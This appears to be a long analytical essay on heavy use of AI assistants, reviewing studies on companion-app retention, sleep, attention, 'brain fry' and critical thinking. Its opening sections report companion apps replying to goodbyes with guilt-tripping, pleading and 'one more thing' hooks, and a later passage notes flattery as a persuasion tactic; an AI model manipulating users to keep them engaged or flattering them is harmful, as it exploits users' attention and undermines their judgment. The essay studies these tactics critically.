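Some chatbots are explicitly designed to encourage continued use. *WaLLM* (2025) describes a WhatsApp chatbot whose designers told its model to write six follow-up questions for each answer, so that users would "want to keep using the chatbot".

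Some companion apps pressure users to stay when they try to leave. According to 404 Media's *New study reveals the manipulative dark patterns of AI chatbots*, an app called Cute AI offers departing users a choice between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". Character.AI warns people who try to delete their accounts that they will lose "the love that we shared".

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, measured how common such messages are and whether they work. They had a language model chat with six companion apps and then sent a scripted goodbye, 200 times per app. Five apps replied manipulatively 37.4% of the time on average, for instance by making the user feel guilty or hinting at a secret. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

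In the experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, then said goodbye. Each got a randomly chosen reply and could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you", with a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
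| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A promise of "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer. Promising one more thing worked best, with an effect size of about 1.0 for time spent chatting, and curiosity explained much of that effect. Anger explained part of the increase in messages after all five replies, while enjoyment and guilt explained none of it. Of the people who kept writing and whose chats the team examined, three quarters said again that they wanted to leave.

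De Freitas and colleagues report increases of "up to 14×", but the multiple is so large because the friendly goodbye led to almost no further messages. The most effective tactic extended conversations by 82 seconds. The participants were also new to Jessie and said goodbye because the experiment told them to. Someone with a two-year attachment might stay much longer, or might have learned to ignore the pleading. In the team's data from three other chatbots, only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, though the share could exceed half in long conversations.

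### Compared with games, social media and phones

The differences between kinds of AI assistant are about as large as the differences between AI and older technologies.

| | Stopping cues | Social pressure | Useful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Few, since there is always something to improve | Mostly from employers | Often substantial |
| Companion app | Few, since the companion always replies | Imitated by the companion | Comfort and stories |
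| Online game | Matches and levels end | Teammates expect the player | Little outside the game |
| Social media | Few, since the feed is endless | Friends, likes and comments | Some news and contacts |
| Smartphone | Depends on the app | Messages await replies | Depends on the app |

Social pressure is the clearest difference between most AI assistants and online games. Shen and colleagues cite research suggesting that online games are more addictive than offline ones partly because other players reinforce the habit. ChatGPT users have no teammates to let down when they close it, so in this respect most assistants should be easier to leave than an online game. Companion apps imitate this pressure by expressing hurt when users try to leave. Programmers may face real pressure from their managers, some of whom, Thomas reports, set quotas for AI-generated code.

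Use of AI assistants is harder to judge than gaming because it can produce something useful. People who play a game until 3 a.m. usually know they did it for fun, but someone who codes with an assistant that late may have a working calendar to show for it, which makes it easier to justify doing the same the next night.

### Who profits from extra use

A social media company funded by advertising earns more when people stay longer. A company that sells AI for a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind every extra answer and earns nothing more from it, so its ideal customer uses the assistant just enough to renew. If the company charges by the token instead, extra use is profitable.

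Growth targets and advertising give AI companies reasons to encourage more use. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* cites an analyst who observed that 80% of ChatGPT users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, which is under three a day. MediaCat argues that keeping people for longer would make ChatGPT more attractive to advertisers. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the free version and the cheapest paid plan in the United States, and the test began in February. That month, Anthropic said that its assistant, Claude, would remain without ads.

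De Freitas and colleagues examined six companion apps in 2025 and found that five sometimes gave manipulative replies when users said goodbye. Of those five, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertising. PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of manipulative replies (59% and 57%), but Chai had the lowest (13.5%), below Replika and Character.AI, which had no ads. All five sold premium add-ons, while Flourish, the app with no manipulative replies, did not. Six apps are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that removing ads would not be enough to remove companies' motive to keep people talking.

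### What the screen-time dispute teaches

Researchers have argued for years about how much harm screens do. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. Those who used more technology reported slightly lower well-being, but technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation. Regularly eating potatoes was almost as strongly associated with lower well-being. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied in *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020) that combining all kinds of screen use, and combining girls with boys, hides stronger links to low well-being, especially for girls who use social media heavily.

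Both sides' figures can be correct. Suppose one user in 250 loses a full standard deviation of well-being, which is a serious harm, and everyone else is unaffected. The difference between the two groups would then account for only about 0.4% of the variation in well-being. An association this small could equally come from a trivial effect on everyone, or from unhappy people using their phones more.

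This is a good reason to distrust early alarms about what AI does to the average user. For the same reason, a small average effect wouldn't show that AI is harmless for everyone. Studies that add up everyone's hours with AI will probably find little effect, because they mix the accountant checking a formula with the student talking to an AI companion at midnight. Studies that follow people who say they can't stop would be more useful.

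### Is it better to be hooked on building things?

Some programmers think the worry is misplaced. Miessler (2026), in *Claude Code Addiction is Addiction to Creation*, argues that people who can't stop using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are really addicted to creating things. People who can't code can now turn their ideas into working apps within minutes. Miessler writes that even if the tool itself were addictive, it would be an upgrade over pornography, Netflix or TikTok.

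Some of what people build in this state turns out to be less useful than it felt. Thomas quotes the software developer Armin Ronacher, who spent two months "excessively prompting" and building tools that felt great but mostly went unused. Thomas also cites a study by the research group METR in which developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The developers used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but the study shows how badly people can misjudge their own productivity while absorbed in the work.

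The programmer's use could still be a problem even if everything they build is excellent. bensadik grants that building is better than scrolling, but argues that real output doesn't make up for lost sleep, just as a workaholic who loves the job is still a workaholic. The ICD-11 criteria for gaming disorder follow the same logic, since they are based on control and harm, not on whether the activity is worthwhile.

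Miessler's comparison works for a person who gives up two hours of TikTok after dinner to build an app, but not for the programmer with the calendar, who is giving up sleep at 2:30 a.m.

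## Does heavy use harm sleep and attention?

Some people lose sleep because of AI assistants, and some workers find supervising AI exhausting. Nobody knows how common either problem is. Most studies of sleep rely on users' own ratings, and most of the evidence on attention comes from surveys, interviews and software that logs activity on people's computers.

### Three links between AI and bad nights

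AI use and poor sleep can go together for three reasons. Using AI may take up time meant for sleep, as when a student chats with a companion app from midnight to 2 a.m. and has to get up at 7. It may leave the user too excited to fall asleep, as when a programmer closes the laptop at 11 p.m. but lies awake until 1, planning the next prompt. Or the poor sleep may come first, as when someone awake and worried at 3 a.m. opens a chatbot because nobody else is up.

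A survey would link using AI at night to worse sleep in all three cases, though the remedies differ. Locking the app after midnight might give the student two more hours of sleep, but it wouldn't help the programmer and would leave the worried person awake without company.

Whether AI use cuts into sleep also depends on what it replaces. A teenager who spends an hour at midnight on Character.AI instead of TikTok sleeps no less than before.

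### How many teenagers use AI at night?

Up to 22% of teenagers used AI apps between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m., according to *Chatbots Are in Our Kids' Beds (Literally)*, a Screenagers blog post by the doctor and filmmaker Delaney Ruston. The figure comes from *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026), which analysed data collected between September 2024 and April 2025 from a parental monitoring app on the devices of 6,488 Americans aged 4 to 17.

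The "up to" figure is for the older of two groups of teenagers. The rate was 22.2% among 1,246 teenagers aged 15 to 17, 16.4% among 2,139 aged 13 and 14, and 18.5% overall. These rates include anyone who did this at least once in seven months, so a single homework session at 10:15 p.m. in October was enough. Counting only those who typed in AI apps at night for at least three minutes in total lowers the older group's rate to 14.9%.

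Most of these children and teenagers can't have lost much sleep to AI. The 2,072 who used AI apps averaged 0.56 minutes of night-time use a day, and the median was zero. Only 811 ever used an AI app at night, and they averaged about 1.4 minutes a day. For comparison, Contemporary Pediatrics' *Adolescents average 50 minutes of smartphone use during school nights* (2026) describes a study of 657 American adolescents, who spent more than 65% of that time on social media. But the heaviest night-time user of AI averaged 84 minutes, which could badly disrupt a teenager's sleep.

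The true figures are probably higher. The monitoring app missed chatbots used in a browser or by voice, and it mostly recorded typing, so it may have missed time spent reading replies. Parents who pay for monitoring may also be stricter than average. The data are more than a year and a half old, and AI use has grown since. Maheux and colleagues did not measure how long anyone slept, and even complete records of night-time use wouldn't show that.

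Ruston's teenage patients often say they turn to chatbots at night for relief from worries. In Ruston's latest film, a boy describes going to ChatGPT at about 2 a.m. because it will let him vent. Ruston concludes that night-time chats are depriving young people of sleep. That is probably true of some, but a boy who needs to vent at 2 a.m. may have been awake anyway. Researchers could check by comparing the times of chats with data from a sleep tracker. If he had already been lying awake for an hour when he opened the app, the app didn't cause that hour of lost sleep, though it may have kept him up longer.

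### What happens to chatbot users' sleep?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Problematic generative AI use and mental health risks among Chinese university students*, surveyed 1,872 students at six universities. They used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar answers, and labelled 19.8% of the students "sleep-disrupted overusers".

The study can't show that overuse disrupted these students' sleep, although the label implies it did. The team sorted students partly by their sleep problems, so it is no surprise that one group slept badly. The sleep questionnaire also covered bedtimes delayed by digital devices or AI, so a student who stayed up with ChatGPT got a worse sleep score even if they then slept well and long enough. A better study would leave that question out and survey the same students more than once, to see whether heavy use or bad sleep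 came first.

Some chatbot users report sleeping better. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a chatbot for mental health support, in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*. The users rated their sleep quality at 4.38 out of 10 at the start and 5.02 four weeks later, a small improvement (*d* = 0.26). They were heavy users, with a median of about 84 minutes a day in the app, though some of that may have been idle time. Those who spent more time in the app reported slightly better sleep at the end, after adjustment for their initial ratings.

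The study doesn't show that Ash improves sleep, because it had no control group. People often download a mental health app during a difficult period, and such periods tend to pass. The analysis included only people who answered both times, so it may have left out users who got nothing from Ash and quit before the four weeks were up. Three of the four authors also worked for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people usually lose an hour of sleep for every hour they spend with a chatbot.

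Chatbots designed to improve sleep or other health habits have had mixed results. The review *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change* found only two studies that measured sleep. One found no significant effect on sleep quality, and the share of people who slept too little rose by 6% over four weeks. The other found a 3% improvement in sleep quality after one week. In *Assessing the Feasibility, Usability, Acceptability, and Efficacy of an AI Chatbot*, people reported better sleep and less severe insomnia after two weeks with a sleep chatbot, but only 44 of 107 participants stuck to the programme. Many never started because they were waiting for the chatbot to message them first.

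Nobody seems to have randomly assigned ordinary chatbot use and then measured sleep. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, but the outcomes they list do not include sleep. A similar experiment that gave everyone a sleep tracker would show whether giving up AI improves sleep on average, although it could miss serious harm to a few people.

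### Developers' nights and weekends

The most dramatic stories of lost sleep come from people who use coding agents. bensadik retells the story of Quentin Rousseau, who couldn't sleep for months and needed prescription medication that blocks the brain's signals to stay awake. Other developers describe waking at 3, 4 or 5 a.m. with prompts already forming in their heads. Closing the laptop earlier might not be enough in these cases, because the problem continues after they go to bed.

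In LeadDev's *'Addictive' agentic coding has developers losing sleep* (2026), Doug Sims, a senior software engineer at Paramount, gives a simple explanation for the lost sleep. Sims always stayed up late when a project felt like a breakthrough, but "now it feels like I'm onto something new every day". That would turn an occasional late night into a habit. Sims expects the ill effects to fade with the excitement, which seems plausible for people who are mainly enjoying the novelty.

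The blogger and programmer Steve Yegge calls AI coding "genuinely addictive" and describes suddenly falling asleep after long sessions. That sounds more like exhaustion than insomnia, and it could happen to someone who sleeps well at night.

Some of the numbers in these stories are hard to believe. bensadik mentions someone who missed 88 hours of sleep in two weeks, or 6.3 hours a night, which would leave a person who needs eight hours with less than two. The stories also overrepresent striking cases, because developers who use coding agents and sleep normally have little reason to post about it. Even among the people LeadDev interviewed, the effects were mixed. The developer Alon Sabi sometimes goes to bed later out of excitement about a project, but also takes more walks because agents now do most of the typing.

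Two companies have figures on when people work. Both sell software for tracking work, and neither measured sleep.

The first company, Multitudes, followed more than 500 developers. Their "out-of-hours commits", code changes submitted outside their normal schedules, rose by 19.6%, according to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*. Tech Waka Podcast's *27% More Productive or Just Working Weekends?* reports that the study lasted 15 months and compared developers' work before and after their teams adopted AI.

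The rise may partly reflect developers producing more code at all hours. They also merged 27.2% more pull requests, which are packages of code changes that the team has approved. Suppose a developer used to make 100 commits a month, 10 of them out of hours. If total commits rose as fast as merged pull requests, the developer would now make 127, 12 of them out of hours, and the out-of-hours share would have fallen from 10% to 9.4%. Without the total number of commits, we can't tell whether developers worked longer in the evenings or just got more done in the same time.

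It is also unclear whether the developers were unable to stop. bensadik uses the same figure as evidence that the work "became harder to put down". Lauren Peate, the head of Multitudes, thinks the longer hours came partly from extra pressure to get more done, which developers described in interviews. If developers work late because their bosses expect more code, the remedy is better management rather than treatment for addiction.

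The second company, ActivTrak (2026), analysed computer activity from 163,638 employees at 1,111 companies. Between 2023 and 2025, average productive time rose by 46% on Saturdays, from 3 hours 10 minutes to 4 hours 37 minutes, and by 58% on Sundays, from 2 hours 30 minutes to 3 hours 58 minutes. LeadDev's claim that AI "has driven" these increases is unsupported and probably wrong. The figures cover all employees, including those who never used AI. AI tools also took up only 0.8% of working time, or about four minutes of an average workday, which seems too little to explain an increase of almost an hour and a half on Saturdays.

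ActivTrak's other figures don't suggest that employees in general struggle to stop working. The average workday became 2% shorter, and the share of employees at risk of burnout fell to 5%. AI users had 9% more days with a healthy amount of work than non-users. Because these are averages, they are compatible with Rousseau's months of bad sleep, but they give no reason to think many office workers share the problem.

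### Switching between tasks

People who worry about attention often mean the ability to stay focused, how much switching between tasks hurts performance, or mental fatigue. Researchers can test each directly.

| | Meaning | A direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained attention | Staying focused on one thing | Watch a screen for 20 minutes and press a key whenever a rare signal appears |
| Task switching | Moving from one task to another | Compare speed and errors when alternating between two tasks and when doing one at a time |
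| Mental fatigue | A temporary decline after long mental effort | Take the same test before and after an afternoon's work |

A programmer who supervises four coding agents all afternoon, switching tasks every few minutes, may be worn out by five o'clock but still able to read a novel for two hours on Sunday. In that case, the work is fragmented and tiring but has not damaged the programmer's ability to concentrate.

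Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, give the best description of such fragmented work in early findings published in Harvard Business Review. Ye spent eight months observing a 200-person technology company and conducted more than 40 interviews. She told Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school that employees used AI to take on work that colleagues used to do or that nobody would have attempted. They also worked on more tasks at once, running AI in the background while they reviewed code or sat in meetings, and some ran several agents simultaneously.

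Breaks also shrank, as employees sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, often without anyone asking them to. This supports bensadik's argument that AI removes natural stopping points, and it comes from someone who watched people work rather than described their own habit.

Ye was most surprised that people's feelings in the moment didn't match their feelings later. While prompting, they talked about momentum and new abilities, but looking back, some felt busier, more stretched and less able to disconnect. If this is typical, developers in the middle of a session can't judge well whether it is time to stop.

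The study covers only one company and doesn't compare it with a similar company that doesn't use AI, so growth or fear of layoffs might explain some of the extra work. Ye says that constant switching and less recovery can impair judgment and increase errors over time. That is plausible, but the study relied on observation and interviews and did not test it.

Some of the extra interruptions come from colleagues. According to LeadDev, the Berkeley researchers saw colleagues repeatedly ask engineers to coach them and review their AI-written code. These requests could take up an afternoon even for an engineer who had never used a coding agent.

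Similarly, in ActivTrak's data, AI users' daily focus time fell by 9%, while non-users' barely changed. ActivTrak's *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026) puts the drop at 23 minutes a day. ActivTrak defines focus time as work on a single task without interruptions, switches or collaboration, and infers it from computer activity.

Focus time measures how people work, not how well they can concentrate. Someone who writes a report while checking facts in ChatGPT may lose focus time with every switch between windows, even if they think only about the report for an hour. The software may also record focus time for someone staring blankly at one document.

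People who adopt AI may also differ in other ways. In a smaller group of 10,584 users, ActivTrak compared the 180 days before each person adopted AI with the 180 days after. Time spent on email rose 104%, and time spent on chat and messaging rose 145%. An AI tool could generate some extra messages, but the tool alone is unlikely to double the time people spend on email. Some of these people may have changed roles or taken on bigger projects around then, which would also leave them less time to focus.

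### "AI brain fry"

The evidence on mental fatigue comes mainly from a survey by the consulting firm BCG. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026) describes it as a study of 1,488 US workers at large companies, and Search Engine Journal dates it to January 2026. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced "brain fry", according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). They described a buzzing feeling or mental fog, with headaches, slower decisions and trouble focusing. One finance director went back and forth with AI until they could no longer tell whether the result made sense, and had to leave it until the next day.

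The 14% figure is the share of workers who said they had *ever* felt mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond their cognitive capacity. A single episode was enough to count, so it is not the share who are regularly exhausted. Respondents also had to decide that AI was the cause, which is hard to know after a day that also included meetings and deadlines.

The survey is more useful for showing which kinds of AI work people find tiring. According to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*, people whose jobs involved a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose jobs involved little. Using AI for routine or repetitive tasks was associated with less burnout, but not necessarily less mental fatigue. The researchers describe burnout as mainly physical and emotional, and say acute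 mental fatigue comes from pushing attention and working memory past their limits.

These results can be consistent with the survey in which most developers said coding agents reduced their mental effort. An agent may halve the effort of fixing one bug, but a developer who supervises four agents, each fixing a different bug, has more to keep track of. That would also explain why BCG found more brain fry among people who felt that AI had increased their workload.

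Brain fry was most common in marketing (26%) and human resources (19%), ahead of software development (18%). Among managers and leaders, the rate was only about 9%. If overseeing coding agents were the main cause, we would expect developers to have the highest rate. Perhaps marketers switch between more tools, or they may be more willing to report brain fry.

The number of tools may matter too. In *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), workers reported higher productivity with up to three AI tools, but lower productivity with four or more. Workers in chaotic jobs may have picked up more tools to cope, so this doesn't show that a fourth tool is harmful. A company could easily test this by giving randomly chosen teams fewer tools.

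Rogelberg also reports that 34% of workers with brain fry intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of the others. Again, people who dislike their jobs may be more likely to find the work exhausting, including using AI. In a later survey by BCG (2026), 41% reported a higher cognitive load, but AI use was also associated with greater job satisfaction. The firm calls this combination a "joy paradox".

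### Does AI shorten attention spans?

None of these studies tested attention, so none of them shows that AI shortens attention spans. ActivTrak logged computer activity, BCG asked people how they felt, and Ye observed and interviewed participants. Zhao and colleagues could have tested attention before and after their participants spent two weeks without AI, but they don't list it among their outcomes. People may give up sooner on hard problems after AI has helped them, but that could reflect lower motivation rather than a weaker ability to focus.

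A convincing study would randomly assign people to work with or without AI for several weeks and give everyone the same attention test at the start and the end. The timing of the last test matters because if the AI group did worse at 5 p.m. on a Friday, they might just be tired. If they still did worse after a week's holiday and plenty of sleep, there would be good reason to worry about their attention spans.

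## Do people think less critically while they use AI?

People often accept an AI assistant's wrong answers, even when a few seconds of checking would reveal the mistake. But they also make many of the same mistakes without AI, and accepting an answer unchecked is often sensible. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers secretly made the AI give wrong answers. The best-known survey is much weaker evidence than headlines about it suggest.

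In these studies, critical thinking mostly means checking claims, weighing evidence and noticing when an answer is wrong. It differs from attention, since someone can concentrate on an AI's answer without asking whether it is true.

### When is checking worth the trouble?

Suppose an accountant asks an AI assistant for a spreadsheet formula. The assistant gets such formulas wrong 2% of the time, and a wrong one would take five hours to fix later. Using the formula unchecked therefore adds an average of six minutes of work (2% of 300 minutes). If testing it takes three minutes and catches every error, the accountant should test it.

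In general, checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check catches a wrong answer, *L* is the cost of an uncaught error and *c* is the cost of the check. If the assistant were wrong only 0.5% of the time, the test would save an average of 1.5 minutes and take three, so the accountant should skip it. The same goes for an assistant that is wrong 2% of the time if the test catches only a third of the errors.

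Putting less mental effort into a task when using AI is not necessarily harmful. Shaw and Nave (2026) coined the term "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, but they also write that deferring to a statistically better system may be "adaptive or even optimal". Deferring becomes harmful when people underestimate how often the AI is wrong or how serious an error would be.

Checking AI's work also takes more effort for people who don't understand the task. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes a software engineering student who used AI to program a backend and a database for the first time. The AI changed so many things at once that the student found it hard to tell whether it was on the right track. Other students in the study relied on AI even more when they got stuck. These are personal accounts, but they suggest how beginners can check AI's work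 least when they most need to.

### Surveys about people's own thinking

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom. People who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking (*r* = −0.68) and did more cognitive offloading (*r* = 0.72). Those who offloaded more also scored lower on critical thinking (*r* = −0.75). Gerlich concludes that AI use reduces critical thinking, partly by encouraging offloading.

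Dolan (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, reports that heavy users in this survey "perform worse on critical thinking assessments". But all eight critical-thinking questions in the published questionnaire ask people to rate themselves, for instance on how often they compare sources and how confident they are that they can spot fake news. A gullible person could feel confident about spotting fake news and so score well on that question. The offloading questions don't mention AI, so someone who googles opening hours and keeps dentist appointments in a phone scores as an offloader. The examples of "AI tools" are virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms, which don't have to use a language model.

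The paper's numbers also conflict. Another table gives a correlation of −0.49 between AI use and critical thinking, and −0.48 between offloading and critical thinking. If the correlation between AI use and critical thinking were −0.68, AI use alone would account for 46% of the variation in critical thinking (0.68²). Yet Gerlich's regression, which includes AI use and seven other terms, accounts for only 24%. Adding terms can't lower that share, so the −0.68 correlation and the regression result can't both be right if they use the same scores. Gerlich (2025), in *Correction*, replaced a different table and left this conflict in place.

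Even if correct, a correlation of −0.68 wouldn't show that using AI weakens critical thinking. People who dislike checking things may be more attracted to AI. Age could also affect both, since younger participants used AI more and rated their critical thinking lower. And people who like to seem thoughtful may exaggerate how often they check sources and understate how often they ask a chatbot. Gerlich's analysis of offloading as the link between AI use and critical thinking doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that AI use comes first.

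*Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested people with seven reasoning questions. Those who agreed more strongly that AI had reduced their patience to struggle with problems tended to score lower (*r* = −0.36). A test is a better measure of critical thinking, but this correlation doesn't show that AI lowered the scores. People who were already bad at such questions may have had little patience with them before AI existed.

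*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) is a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, asked about particular tasks instead of general habits and collected 936 examples of its use. Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. One teacher, for instance, noticed that an AI-generated picture for a lesson on hand washing had no soap dispensers, and changed the prompt.

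Participants were less likely to report critical thinking on tasks where they were confident in the AI, and more likely to where they were confident in themselves. They also tended to say that thinking took less effort with AI. People who were confident in their own skills reported more effort, especially in evaluating and applying the AI's answers, perhaps because they knew enough to notice its mistakes.

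This pattern could be entirely healthy. Someone who trusts an assistant to fix commas but not to interpret medical symptoms would report thinking less critically about the commas, and that would be sensible. Lee and colleagues did not measure the quality of the finished work, so their survey can't show whether participants' trust was sensible or complacent. But some participants gave worrying reasons for not thinking critically, including time pressure and not knowing how to improve an answer in an unfamiliar field.

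### The "cognitive surrender" experiments

Shaw and Nave avoided self-ratings by giving people problems with known answers. They used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. In the most famous puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents for the ball and $1.05 for the bat.

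In the first experiment, 359 people solved the puzzles in a university laboratory. They were randomly assigned to work alone (121 people) or with ChatGPT (238 people), which ran GPT-4o and which they could consult as much or as little as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made ChatGPT give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, along with a short explanation.

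Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8%. The table shows how many puzzles people got right in this experiment and in a later one that added money and feedback. The AI columns include puzzles where people never opened the chat.

| | No AI | Correct AI | Wrong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
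| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The figure of 79.8% overstates how persuasive the AI was. People who worked alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and the AI's wrong answer was one that tempts people even without AI. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. If the wrong AI affected only the 52.8% of puzzles on which people consulted it, it led to about 27 fewer correct answers per 100 consultations (14.3 ÷ 0.528). In most of the other cases where people followed it, they would probably have been wrong without it.

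By the same calculation, people gained about 46 correct answers per 100 consultations in which the AI was correct. Overall, people with an assistant that was wrong half the time got about 51% of the puzzles right, slightly more than people who worked alone.

People with AI gained more in confidence than in accuracy. They rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for people without it. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the AI were not reliably less confident. This is the more worrying result, because people who are sure of an answer have little reason to check it.

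Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender as adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces the person's own judgment. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people use a tool but keep reasoning. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts this distinction. The distinction is useful, but the experiments couldn't observe it directly. When people consulted the AI and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following it as surrender (73.2% of cases across all the experiments) and correcting it as offloading (19.7%). In the remaining cases, people rejected the AI's answer but gave another wrong one. Someone who worked on the bat-and-ball problem for two minutes, reached the wrong answer of 10 cents and then saw the AI agree would count as having surrendered.

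Some people were much more likely than others to follow wrong answers. People who trusted AI more followed them more often, while those with higher fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) or a greater liking for effortful thinking followed them less often. Believing that an AI has feelings seems to have a different effect from believing that it is clever. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a study in which people who thought an AI had emotions were, if anything, slightly less likely to take its advice.

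In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. The limit didn't make people noticeably more likely to follow a wrong AI (72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without), but it made their accuracy depend heavily on whether the AI was correct. With the limit, people who consulted the AI at least twice got 71.3% of puzzles right when it was correct and 12.1% when it was wrong.

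The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested whether money and feedback would make people more careful. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had got each puzzle right. They rejected wrong AI answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed correct AI answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones rather than more suspicious of AI.

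Even so, they followed more than half of the wrong answers. The table also shows that money and feedback helped people just as much when they had no AI. When people had both money and feedback, wrong AI answers left them about 19 percentage points below their unaided score, compared with about 12 points otherwise. Each person's unaided score comes from only one puzzle, so the difference between those gaps is uncertain, but there is no sign that they reduced the harm.

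Perhaps 20 cents was too little to make checking worthwhile. Ignoring the lottery, someone who perfectly checked an assistant that is wrong half the time would earn an average of 10 cents extra per puzzle. If each check takes a minute, that is $6 an hour, and some people may reasonably have decided not to check. An accountant who could lose five hours to a bad formula has a much better reason to do so.

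Shaw and Nave's experiments covered 1,372 people and 9,593 attempts at puzzles, but they used only one kind of puzzle, with a chat window right beside it. That is too narrow to establish their view, reported by their business school, Wharton (2026), that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do.

### Does money or feedback make people more careful?

Shaw and Nave always combined money with feedback, so their results can't show which one helped. Later experiments by other teams suggest that feedback can make a large difference and money a smaller one. Those teams also found the same basic problem with other kinds of questions.

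In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an assistant that argued for an answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. An assistant with a record of being right persuaded this group 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one with a record of being wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not significant, so these participants apparently couldn't tell a reliable assistant from an unreliable one.

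Trust usually started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, which is another reason to worry about sycophantic assistants. Jones and colleagues point out that people often don't get timely feedback outside the laboratory. An accountant may not discover a bad formula until an audit nine months later, and by then may have used the same assistant for hundreds of other formulas.

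In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, and tested financial incentives in three of the experiments. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because their AI model nearly always got these wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time.

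In the second experiment, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Among them, people with AI consulted it slightly less and got 17% right, but they still declined to answer only 2% of the time. Reminding people of the stakes before every question raised that rate to 8%, compared with 41% for people without AI. In the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does above many search results, people with AI declined to answer 7% of the time.

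Participants didn't know that the AI was usually wrong, so its errors don't rule out sensible delegation as an explanation for these results, contrary to what Marcoccia and colleagues argue. Several leading models answered many of the same questions correctly, so it was reasonable to expect an AI to know about films. With 10 cents to win or lose, answering pays whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. People with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5. If that figure is a percentage, answering was the right choice given what they believed. Their mistake was to overestimate this AI on this subject, and telling them how often it had been wrong might have helped more than telling them to think harder.

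## Are people worse at thinking for themselves once the AI is gone?

People who get answers from an AI assistant often do worse than others when they have to work alone soon afterwards. Several randomized trials support this, though in other trials people learned more with AI. There is much less evidence that AI weakens skills people already have, and no study shows that it makes people less intelligent in general.

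People can do worse without AI for three reasons. A student whose chatbot does all the homework on fractions may never learn fractions. An accountant who learned to write spreadsheet formulas ten years ago may lose some of that skill after two years of asking AI for them. And someone who has had ten minutes of instant answers may not feel like working hard on the next problem, even if they know how to solve it. The student needs lessons and the accountant needs practice, but the third person may need only a short break.

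### Ten minutes with AI, then none

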